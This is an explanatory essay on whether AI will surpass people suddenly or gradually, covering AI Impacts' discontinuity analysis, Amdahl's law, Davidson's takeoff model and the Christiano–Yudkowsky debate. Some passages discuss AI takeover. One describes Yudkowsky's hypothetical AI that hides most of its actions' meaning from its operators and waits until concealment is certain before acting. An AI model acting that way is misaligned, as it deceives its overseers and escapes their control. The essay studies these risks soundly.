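# When AI overtakes people in the last domains where they lead: sudden break or gradual change?

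## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some kinds of work far better than people and others much worse. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the same model can exceed experts at one task and fail at a closely related one. Some of these failures disappear with each generation of models. Researchers disagree about what happens when the last of them disappear.

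Some people expect a sudden break. In their view, a system that lacks a few human abilities remains a tool, however good it is at everything else, because people have to supply what is missing. Once a system gains those abilities, it no longer needs people and can soon do things that no earlier system came close to doing. Others expect gradual change. They think the last gaps will close much as the earlier ones did, through a series of systems that each improve somewhat on the one before. By the time the final gap closes, slightly weaker systems will have been at work for years, and the world will have had to adjust to them.

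Few people on either side doubt that AI will keep improving. Much of the disagreement is about what "sudden" means and what is supposed to change suddenly.

### Moravec's flooded landscape

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) described human competence as a landscape and improving computers as water slowly flooding it, a picture many people still have in mind. The high ground stands for what people do easily because survival long depended on it: moving about, coordinating hand and eye, and dealing with one another. The foothills stand for chess and proving theorems, which only a few people do, and only with effort. The lowlands stand for arithmetic and rote memorisation.

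In Moravec's account, the flood had begun about half a century earlier, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks. It had reached the foothills by the time he wrote, less than a year after IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. At the rate he saw, the water would cover the summits within another half century, or by about 2048.

The flood in Moravec's picture rises steadily, and he described no jump at the end. He expected that once the highest peaks were under water, machines would converse as intelligently as any person on any subject. As long as people still lead in one skill, anything that requires that skill depends on them. The picture leaves open whether overtaking people in that last skill would simply add one more skill to those machines have mastered, or would also let them do things they could not do before. By then, machines would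 be far ahead of people in the skills where they overtook them early, and those who expect a sudden gain in power tend to start their argument from that lead.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) applies the same image to paid work. It contrasts a tide that lifts AI performance across many tasks at once with waves that each break over a narrower band of tasks.

### What counts as a jump

To say whether progress is sudden, one needs a measure and a past trend to compare it with. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the most careful definition in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. By the group's definition, a discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes a measure substantially above the level expected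 from past progress. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year and a single new system adds 60, the discontinuity is six years.

AI Impacts gives computer chess as an example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) keeps a rating list of chess programs, and the top rating had climbed for decades. In 2007 it jumped by a bit over five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts counts that as a discontinuity, though it treats only jumps of more than about ten years as large. The example also shows that a discontinuity need not be dramatic. Machines had beaten the world champion a decade earlier, and hardly anyone outside computer chess had reason to notice the 2007 jump.

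The definition leaves room for judgement about how to extend the old trend, since a straight line and an exponential through the same points can give quite different answers. The choice of measure matters even more. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. When the first one was made, the number of Xootrs in the world went from zero to one, which the formula counts as infinitely many years of progress. The group sets such first appearances aside, since every measure that starts at zero has one. It also expects narrow measures to jump more than broad ones. For example, it expects the distance one can travel per dollar to jump more for Xootrs than for scooters in general, and more for scooters than for all means of transport. Since anyone can find a discontinuity by making the measure narrow enough, the question worth arguing about is whether discontinuities occur in measures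 that people already cared about and were already trying to improve.

Continuous progress can still be fast. The AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French research centre, separates continuity from speed by treating continuity as a matter of surprise, meaning whether the next system departs from what the current trend would predict. Suppose that some measure of AI ability has doubled every four months for years. It then grows eightfold in a year and about five-hundredfold in three. This growth is continuous, and anyone could have predicted the next point by extending the trend. A school system that revises its curriculum every five years would still be overwhelmed. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point with Mount Everest. The mountain's face is continuous, since each spot is only slightly above or below the spots beside it, but it is still too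 steep for anyone to want to ski down.

Change can be both fast and continuous, but people have often talked past one another because the field's older vocabulary did not separate speed from continuity. The usual term is "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from around the human level to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, gives two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over some period of four years before it first doubles within a single year.

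Christiano's "slow" describes only the order of events, in which a very large upheaval comes before an even larger one. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years, as in his scenario, requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which the world economy as a whole has never reached.

How long the change takes also matters, whether or not it is continuous. If AI passed through every level between human and far superhuman in a single week, the change might be continuous, but nobody would have time to build a business on the intermediate systems, learn from their accidents or write a law about them. The hope that people will adjust along the way depends on intermediate systems lasting long enough to be used.

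### Ability, power and effect

The debate is also confusing because three different things can be sudden or gradual. A system's *ability* is how well it scores on tasks. Its *power* is what it can bring about in the world. Its *effect* is how it changes output and daily life.

AI Impacts mentions a case in which ability, power and effect change at different speeds. In a version with invented numbers, shipwrights extend the range of their boats by 10 kilometres every year, and an island lies 105 kilometres from their coast. The range grows from 90 to 100 to 110 kilometres, and in the last of those years sailors can reach the island for the first time. Ability has risen steadily, but power has jumped. The effect may take a generation, because one crew lands in the first year and the harbour, farms and trade follow over decades.

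Conversely, a sudden jump in ability can leave power almost unchanged. A new hull that doubled the range from 110 to 220 kilometres overnight would be a discontinuity of eleven years in ability. But if the sea beyond the first island were empty for another 300 kilometres, power would hardly change.

Whether even the landing counts as a discontinuity depends on the measure. If the measure is whether boats can reach the island, it had always been zero, so under AI Impacts' rule the landing doesn't count, just as the first scooter doesn't. On a broader measure, such as the area of land within reach, the same landing would count if earlier boats had been adding land slowly and steadily. People who agree on every fact about the boats can therefore still disagree about whether anything discontinuous occurred.

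The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* make a similar distinction between "capabilities takeoff speed", the rate at which AI improves, and "impact takeoff speed", the rate at which its influence on the world grows. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three successive stages: a system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; organisations deploy it widely; and measurable changes appear in productivity, labour markets or security. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

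Sarma and colleagues' stages don't treat power separately, even though a system could be able to do great harm or great good while it is still inside one laboratory. They acknowledge this when they advise that security measures should follow capability and not wait for wide deployment. Power is what matters most to anyone worried about a sudden seizure of control, and neither test scores nor economic statistics measure it directly.

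AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to gain the ability to do all human work long before that ability had its full effect, according to results cited by Sarma and colleagues. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to use, the median date was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions, since different wordings of the same milestone can move the answers by ten or fifteen years, but wording seems unlikely to account for all of it.

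### Who has held what

The older view is that the break will be sudden. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". By 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was defending a version of this idea in which an AI that improves itself far surpasses the human level with little warning. Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence brought the scenario to a wide public in 2014. He also thought AI was more likely to move from human level to superintelligence quickly than slowly.

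On the other side, the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and expected improvements to spread across many projects and firms, with no single system getting far ahead of the rest of the world. Christiano and Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, independently published cases for gradual change in February 2018. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that she did not find the arguments for a discontinuity compelling, but that many people who had thought about the matter gave substantial probability to a sudden local takeoff, and she suspected that she was missing something. AI Impacts also calls the question open, but sees no good reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies generally, where such jumps are very rare. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued the point at length in 2021 without settling it.

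Grace was drawn to the subject by the question of whether advanced AI would let a small group, or the AI systems themselves, take over the world. She thought this was possible without a sudden jump in anything, but less likely. AI Impacts similarly holds that a decisive advantage for one party, or a single all-important moment of deployment, arguably requires a large discontinuity. Someone who plans mainly for such events is assuming that change will be sudden, whether or not they say so.

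Many economists focus on AI's economic effects and stress bottlenecks. They argue that tasks AI cannot yet do, or that regulation, factories and habits slow down, hold back the whole economy. Sarma and colleagues describe a group of "economic skeptics" who may grant that AGI-level systems will arrive soon and still expect no economic transformation until the 2040s or later. Skeptics who grant this agree with Yudkowsky about the curve of test scores but disagree about what the scores would lead to, and how soon.

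The best-known current version of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread as electricity did. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) distinguishes four stages: better models, new products, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around the technology. The last stage, he claims, takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since he compares AI's eventual importance to that of the industrial revolution. He says the framework holds unless some future discontinuity intervenes, such as AI systems building their own successors, but even then he denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

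Gradual change can also be harmful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts the sudden takeovers described by Yudkowsky and Bostrom with newer scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh (2025) and Kulveit and colleagues (2025). In these newer scenarios, people gradually lose influence over their institutions as AI systems outdo them in one domain after another.

Many people who expect no discontinuity still expect the change to be very fast. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, a pace compatible with a perfectly smooth curve. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how fast such a smooth change might be. He assumed that ability grows continuously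 with computing power and better algorithms, then asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year if they gave it priority. His measure therefore falls somewhere between what AI can do and its actual economic effect. He chose it partly because growth in output might lag far behind AI's abilities.

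In Davidson's simulations, the median time from partial to complete automation of mental work was about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than a decade. His best guess was that going from complete automation to systems far beyond people at nearly everything would take less than another year. These figures are uncertain because they depend heavily on how much more computing power and algorithmic progress the last stretch requires. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, but his plausible range ran from 10 to 100 million. The simulations do show that a model can produce complete automation in about three years without assuming a sudden jump.

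## Why might an AI gain new powers when its last weakness goes?

The case for a sudden gain in power starts from the fact that most jobs need several skills at once, and being very good at one rarely makes up for being incompetent at another. A courier who knows every street in the city but cannot read the labels will deliver very few parcels.

AI Impacts calls this reasoning the uneven skills argument. Suppose a job requires ten skills, each to some minimum standard. A machine's skills improve at different rates, so it can't do the job alone until the slowest one reaches the standard. By then the other nine have kept improving, and in some of them the machine is far ahead of any person. The first machine that can do the whole job therefore does most of it much better than a person, and there is never a machine that is roughly as good as a person at every part.

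AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive alone in all circumstances. That skill could have improved smoothly for years while people still did the driving and cyclists gained little from it. Once self-driving cars became common, bicycle safety might improve suddenly without any jump in the cars' ability. AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to AI in general, arguing that the first system able to automate a wide variety of tasks as well as people do them would automate them much better in some respects.

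### The arithmetic of the last human share

The effect is easiest to see with speed. Suppose a job would take a person 100 hours, and a machine works 100 times faster. If a person must still do 10 of those hours, the machine does the other 90 hours of work in 54 minutes, and the whole job takes 10.9 hours. Together they are only about nine times faster than a person alone, because the person's part takes up nearly all the time.

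Let h be the share of the original work that a person must still do, and M the number of times faster the machine does the rest. If the parts come one after another, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/M)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence.

| Share left to a person (h) | Speed-up if the machine is 100 times faster | Speed-up if the machine is 1,000 times faster |
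|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose one missing skill accounts for all of the 10 per cent, and engineers add it in a single step. With the slower machine, the team goes from 9 times human speed to 100 times, an elevenfold gain. Now suppose the person's share falls in stages, from 10 per cent to 5, 2, 1 and then zero. The speed-up rises from 9 to 17, 34, 50 and 100, and no step more than doubles it. If the steps were a year apart, the same total gain would look like a few years of very good progress.

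The comparison between the two machines fits less well with gradual change. While a person keeps 10 per cent of the work, making the machine ten times faster raises the team's speed by less than a tenth. Almost all of that improvement takes effect at once, when the person's share goes. Removing the person multiplies the team's speed by 1 + h(M − 1), where h is the person's share of the work and M is the machine's speed relative to a person's. That is about 11 for the slower machine and about 101 for the faster one. So the longer a weakness lasts while everything else improves, the bigger the jump when it goes. With the faster machine, even going from 1 per cent to zero makes the team about 11 times as fast. Shrinking the human share in steps removes the jump only if the steps continue until h is small compared with 1/M.

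In *The Shape of AI* (2025), an essay on the blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes a real case that comes close to these numbers. Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of the medical evidence on a question. The work took two days, against an estimated 12 work-years by the usual methods, and the system was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1 per cent of the errors, but because of them an expert still had to handle the unusual cases. At about 230 working days a year, 12 work-years is about 2,760 days, so the machine's part went roughly 1,400 times faster. If the expert's part took 1 per cent of the original effort, or about 28 days, the whole job would go about 93 times faster.

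Most jobs have slow parts besides the people doing them. Mollick points out that even if AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials, dose them and watch what happens. In the formula, that wait limits the speedup just as a person's share of the work does, and it remains after AI takes over that share. The sudden hundredfold gain is therefore most plausible for work that is almost all thinking and typing.

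### What people can lend to an incomplete machine

The uneven skills argument depends on a machine replacing a person all at once. AI Impacts objects that this seems usually false, since people can generally use an incomplete technology and supply what it lacks, as they once did in human-machine chess teams. For example, self-driving cars will not suddenly improve navigation, because human drivers already let computers choose the route. Where people can use a machine's strengths this way, they get most of the benefit before the machine can work alone.

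Toner (2025), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, thinks people may go on covering AI's weak spots for quite a long time, as she explains in her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She thinks organisations that learn to combine people and AI well will have a large advantage. If so, much of the economy may have changed before any system can take over a remote worker's whole job.

AI Impacts also objects that the same argument would apply whenever one kind of process replaces another, since the new process should be far better in some respects by the time it is good enough in all of them. Such replacements are common, but large jumps are very rare, so the effect cannot often be large. The group considers the uneven skills argument answered, unless it has missed a pattern of such jumps or AI is a special case.

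It may well have missed some jumps of this kind, as it acknowledges, because they can look like the first appearances it excludes. For most skilled jobs, the amount of work done with no person involved has always been zero, so the first system to do any would not count as a discontinuity, however large its effects.

A better reason to treat AI as special is that people can use a machine's knowledge of the roads, for example, but not its speed of thought. AI Impacts concedes that a computer that thinks very fast but drives unsafely can't pass its speed to a human driver. Likewise, the expert in the Cochrane case gains a great deal from the machine's reading but can't answer odd questions any faster because of it.

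An AI's ability to run many copies of itself is also hard to share with people. AI Impacts considers whether a finished system could be dangerous or valuable because its owners could quickly make a huge number of copies, and replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can run on millions of computers within days, but the player it replaces on each one was only slightly worse. Copying may enlarge a jump that has another cause, but it can't cause one by itself.

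That answer works if the slightly worse system could also run in large numbers, but a system that still needs people cannot always do so. A company might have 1,000 experts and enough computers for 50,000 copies of its AI. If each copy takes up 10 per cent of an expert's time, the experts can support 10,000 copies. At 5 per cent they can support 20,000, and at 2 per cent they can support 50,000, which is all the computers can run. Going from 2 per cent to zero would add no copies. Whether the last step matters therefore depends on whether the company runs out of people or computers first. A company that expects to need fewer experts has reason to buy computers in advance.

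A person who does only 1 per cent of the work on a project can still stop it by refusing to do that part. For anyone worried about AI systems or their owners seizing power, people's ability to refuse may matter far more than the delay they cause. They lose it only when their share of the work reaches zero, so even a smooth decline in that share ends with a change in who has to agree. In practice, the change may not come exactly at zero. A tired supervisor who approves everything has given up the power to refuse long before the AI could work without supervision, and a law that requires human approval can preserve that power long afterwards.

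### Is there a last weakness at all?

These arguments assume that an AI has a list of weaknesses and that somebody will eventually fix the last one. Philosophers have criticized a related assumption, that AI progresses along a single scale from below human level, to human level, to far above it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes some current systems as "savants" that far exceed people at some tasks but fail at others most adults find basic. Schneider notes that engineers would have to make today's chatbots worse at some things, as well as better at others, to make them perform like a normal person. She warns that anyone who expects AI to become just like us before it surpasses us may be caught off guard.

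Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and reject the scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There is no uniquely correct list of goals and environments, or way to weight them, so there is no uniquely correct total. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, just as reasonable, might give a very different number. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that graphs of AI progress have a related problem. A small rise in a test score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse, so the size of a jump on such a graph may be a poor guide to how much the system has changed.

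This criticism partly supports the uneven skills argument, because if AI never passes through a broadly humanlike stage, a system that finally meets every human minimum will be far above people in many respects. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any system will meet them all, which weakens the argument. They expect people to keep some strengths for as long as human and machine minds work differently. They add that every mind has blind spots, and that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

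The claim that people will keep some strengths seems weaker than the argument against a single scale of ability. Mollick describes a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI's abilities all keep growing but stay as uneven as ever, while human ability stays about where it is. Eventually AI is better than people even at its worst skill. AI and people are built differently, so AI's mix of abilities will be strange, but it doesn't follow that any of them will stay below the human level.

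An AI can replace a person at a particular job despite having weaknesses that don't matter for that job. An AI accountant, for example, doesn't need to be able to climb trees. The idea of a last weakness therefore makes sense for a particular job, even if it doesn't for intelligence as a whole, and AI will overcome its last weakness in different jobs in different years. Toner gives the example of a colleague who manages her research centre's finances, which involves using several awkward university websites, working from guidance documents that may be out of date, and knowing whom to phone for an exception. Toner suspects that a system built to handle all this at Georgetown would be of little use elsewhere. If many last weaknesses are like this, AI will overcome them one workplace at a time.

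### Do an AI's skills rise together?

How the last gaps close also depends on whether skills improve separately. In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, says this is not true of AI. In her Yale Review essay, she gives the example of a simple sum about a boy picking kiwis. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on such problems when the question included an irrelevant detail, such as five of the kiwis being smaller than average.

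Results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, seem to suggest the opposite. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means they put the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

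In two studies, one general score accounts for most of the variation in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79 per cent in July 2026 for 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) on twelve benchmarks. For tests of people, the share is usually 40 to 60 per cent, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

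Some of this agreement comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a collection of old and new models will make all skills seem to rise together. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the general factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to about 60 per cent, but the factor remained strong. Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark that imitates paid work from the eleven others. Three factors predicted somewhat better than one with the statistical methods that fitted best, but one factor predicted better with other methods.

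Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024. But the earlier group had eight models and the later one only four, far too few to establish a trend. Zhu's much larger and more recent sample gives little sign that the general factor has broken up, although the benchmarks are different.

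Even a perfect correlation between skills would not refute the uneven skills argument, because correlations compare models with each other and the argument is about how models compare with people. Imagine ten models that score three to four times as high as an expert on one test and half to nine-tenths as high on another. If both tests rank the models in the same order, the rank correlation is perfect, yet every model is far above the expert on the first test and below the expert on the second. Mitchell can therefore be right about each model's strange failures while Epoch AI is right that better models tend to be better at nearly everything.

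The correlations do bear on how a gap will close. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI's Burnham distinguishes a "deep" explanation from a "contingent" one. If the deep explanation is right, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. The contingent explanation is that the skills are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. Burnham finds slight evidence for the contingent explanation in Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at carrying out computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues (2025), who built a single scale for comparing models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also accept that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

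If the deep explanation is right, the last weakness in a job should shrink along with the others, and people should see its end coming. If the contingent explanation is right, a weakness may persist for years because nobody is working on it, then go quickly once somebody does. Mollick describes a small case of this second pattern. AI systems had long been able to summarise a book well enough for a slide presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google released a much better image generator in late 2025, its software could draw each slide as a picture, and the presentations improved abruptly. Mollick expects many such jumps. He also observes that each one so far has left new places where people are needed, which suggests a series of moderate jumps more than one enormous one.

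### A candidate for the last weakness

A much larger jump would need a single weakness that limits AI in nearly every job. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, proposed that AI models' inability to learn on the job is such a weakness. A human editor gets better over six months by noticing small things about what the employer and the audience like. A model can pick up some of this during a conversation, but loses it when the conversation ends. Patel expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" when researchers solved this problem. Copies of one system could work in every occupation and pool what they learned, which no group of people can do. He thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent in practice, even without better algorithms.

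Yet Patel did not expect the solution to arrive suddenly. He expected plenty of warning because companies have an incentive to release a broken early version before a good one, and he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. Commenters on the essay also described ways the gap could close gradually. Ryan Greenblatt argued that models already learn somewhat as people do, but are worse at checking their own work and need more examples, and that both weaknesses were shrinking. Another commenter, who had helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, imagined developers retraining a model on its recent work every week, and later every day.

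In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay of December 2025, Patel extended the point to competition between companies. He predicted that rivals would soon copy whichever laboratory made the first advance, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years after that. A reader largely agreed, but objected that in a field as complicated as AI research, automating all of the work is probably worth far more than automating 90 to 99 per cent of it. The formula supports this objection when machines are very fast. If a machine works 1,000 times faster than a person, an early version of on-the-job learning that cut the human share of the work from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would make the team nine times faster. Removing the last 1 per cent would make it eleven times faster again.

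## Can steady gains in ability produce a sudden gain in power?

Power can also jump without a weakness disappearing, if one level of ability brings far greater rewards than the level just below it, as happened when the shipwrights' boats could finally reach the island. AI Impacts calls such a level a payoff threshold. With AI, the jump might be in economic value or in the ability to take over the world. Someone with a map could have worked out when the boats' jump would come, but the boats' record alone would not have been enough.

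One such threshold, the human level, would be specific to AI. It would matter because people run the world and are therefore the competition, even if nothing else about that level is special. A machine might win nothing while it is slightly worse than people at business or war, then win everything once it is slightly better. If every human firm charges £100 for a job, for example, a machine that charges £101 gets no work, but it gets all of the work if it cuts its price to £99.

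AI Impacts replies that people differ from one another. If human firms charge anything from £50 to £200, the machine at £101 already has plenty of customers, and cutting £2 wins it a few more. How the machine compares with people also varies by task, so its share of all work should climb gradually. AI Impacts would take the threshold more seriously if people turned out to be almost equally good at some mental skill that matters everywhere.

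This reply suits markets with many buyers better than contests with a single prize. An army that is slightly better than its enemy may win the whole war, and variation among soldiers elsewhere doesn't make the result less one-sided. Even then, the machine will usually face people equipped with somewhat older machines rather than unaided people, and the outcome will depend heavily on how much older those machines are.

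### What people will pay to cross a threshold

If people can see that crossing a threshold would bring a large gain, they will spend heavily to cross it early, and the spending will use up much of the gain. AI Impacts imagines that extra bullet speed makes guns only a little more useful, except that they become a hundred times more useful when bullets travel just over 500 metres per second. Existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second. Buyers would pay up to a hundred times more for the faster gun, so manufacturers will make it even if it costs nearly a hundred times more to produce.

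In an example with invented prices, an ordinary gun costs $100 and is worth $100 to its buyer, while the fast one is worth $10,000. Nobody makes the fast gun while it would cost $20,000 to make. When the cost falls to $9,500, somebody does, and bullet speed jumps from 100 to 500 metres per second. But the value a buyer gets for each dollar rises only from $1 to about $1.05. It reaches $2 when the cost falls to $5,000, and $10 when it falls to $1,000. The hundredfold gain arrives gradually, as manufacturers cut their costs.

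By this reasoning, jumps should be more common in technical measures than in the things people want. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well history supports it. Its one supporting example is nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

I find that case less reassuring than it looks.

If a single aircraft can destroy a country's cities, its government will care little about the price of the explosive. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and no rival could simply have bought the same power at the same price per tonne. But the American stockpile was small, and four years without a nuclear rival did not give the country control of the world, so a sudden gain in power can be real and still fall well short of decisive.

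The investment argument also assumes that somebody knows the threshold exists. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree sharply about this in a transcript where they discuss Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that could be discovered but that few people know yet. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first nuclear pile was a tiny part of military research. If building powerful AI involves such a secret, somebody could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else has spent a hundred million.

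Christiano expects people to see powerful AI coming and to invest accordingly. He thinks results like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, happen when a large laboratory enters a field that small teams had led. He doesn't expect such a jump in an industry that has already invested trillions. Yudkowsky grants that powerful AI might arrive during such an investment boom, but thinks this would be unusual in the history of technology.

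For investment to smooth the change, more money must also get developers across the threshold earlier. A hundred times the budget may not produce a missing idea any sooner, and some thresholds are ones nobody wants to cross. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. If it has aims they would object to, it has reason to do nothing suspicious until it is certain of hiding everything, and then it has reason to act. No company would pay to reach that point early, and operators might not know how close they were. Investment would do nothing to smooth this change, though the example depends on the AI having such aims.

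### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano argues that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful. The weaker AI would already transform the world, producing growth and military capabilities almost as great as those the stronger AI would produce. He therefore expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year.

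Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse version, but denies that it must be nearly as useful or arrive much earlier. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile started a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago, there was a pile that almost could. The two differed in their multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with a million fissions, then after 10,000 generations there are about 45 fissions per generation with a factor of 0.999 and about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. Likewise, the Wright brothers had earlier prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. The pile example shows that a nearly identical precursor can be nearly useless, but not whether AI that improves AI has a threshold of this kind.

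Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of its machinery but far less than 10 per cent of humanity's impact. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can. AI Impacts agrees, and adds that people may owe their success more to language and shared inventions than to individual intelligence. Yudkowsky still thinks the example proves that a modest change to a brain selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals can produce one that builds spaceships. AI developers might find a similar change.

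That shows a sudden gain in power is possible, but not how useful AI will be beforehand. Christiano expected developers to reach general-purpose AI while it was still weaker than people, and Yudkowsky called this very plausible. Today's chatbots fit that expectation well, since they will attempt almost any subject and still fail at many tasks. Yudkowsky objected, however, that a weak general system might not spend years transforming the economy before a much stronger one replaces it.

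He also thinks that regulation would hold back useful intermediate systems, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when permission to sell it takes years. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world. Christiano answers that there is plenty left to improve, including factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and that countries are unlikely to all forbid such improvements. But he concedes that if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day change their minds, a very fast takeoff is likely.

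Regulation limits AI's effect more than its power. The owner of an unapproved system, or a government in an emergency, could still use it against a slightly better one. So Yudkowsky's point about permits explains why economic statistics might give no warning. To show that power would jump, he would also have to show that earlier systems would be useless or far behind.

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which sets out the views of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, frames the disagreement as whether existing systems will keep improving along their current trends or new kinds of system will arrive that improve much faster. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that rapid improvement during one system's training matters only if the finished system is much better than the one before it.

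Even Christiano's slow takeoff could feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year, human output grows by 3 per cent a year, and both equal 100 in the same year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
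| 4 years before | 1 | 90 | |
| 3 years before | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 years before | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 1 year before | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| AI equals people | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 year after | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Output more than doubles over the first four years and then doubles again in a single year, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. A government that waited for growth above 20 per cent before acting would have only a year left before that one-year doubling began.

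### Which predictions can be checked?

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view implied extraordinary events at the end but nothing in particular beforehand. They still discussed several developments that are now easier to judge.

One was Codex, OpenAI's system for writing code, which was new in 2021. Christiano thought it was not yet useful and expected it to improve in small steps, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Five doublings from $10 million make $320 million. Coding assistants now earn many times that, so Christiano's figure was far too low. But he was right that they would improve through a long series of usable products.

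Christiano was also right that investment in AI would climb steeply, but so far he has been wrong about Nvidia, the chip designer. He believed it sold its processors at about ten times their cost, and expected competitors to erode that margin and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia has instead remained the dominant supplier. This error matters because his case against a runaway leader relies on rivals catching up quickly when there is money to be made.

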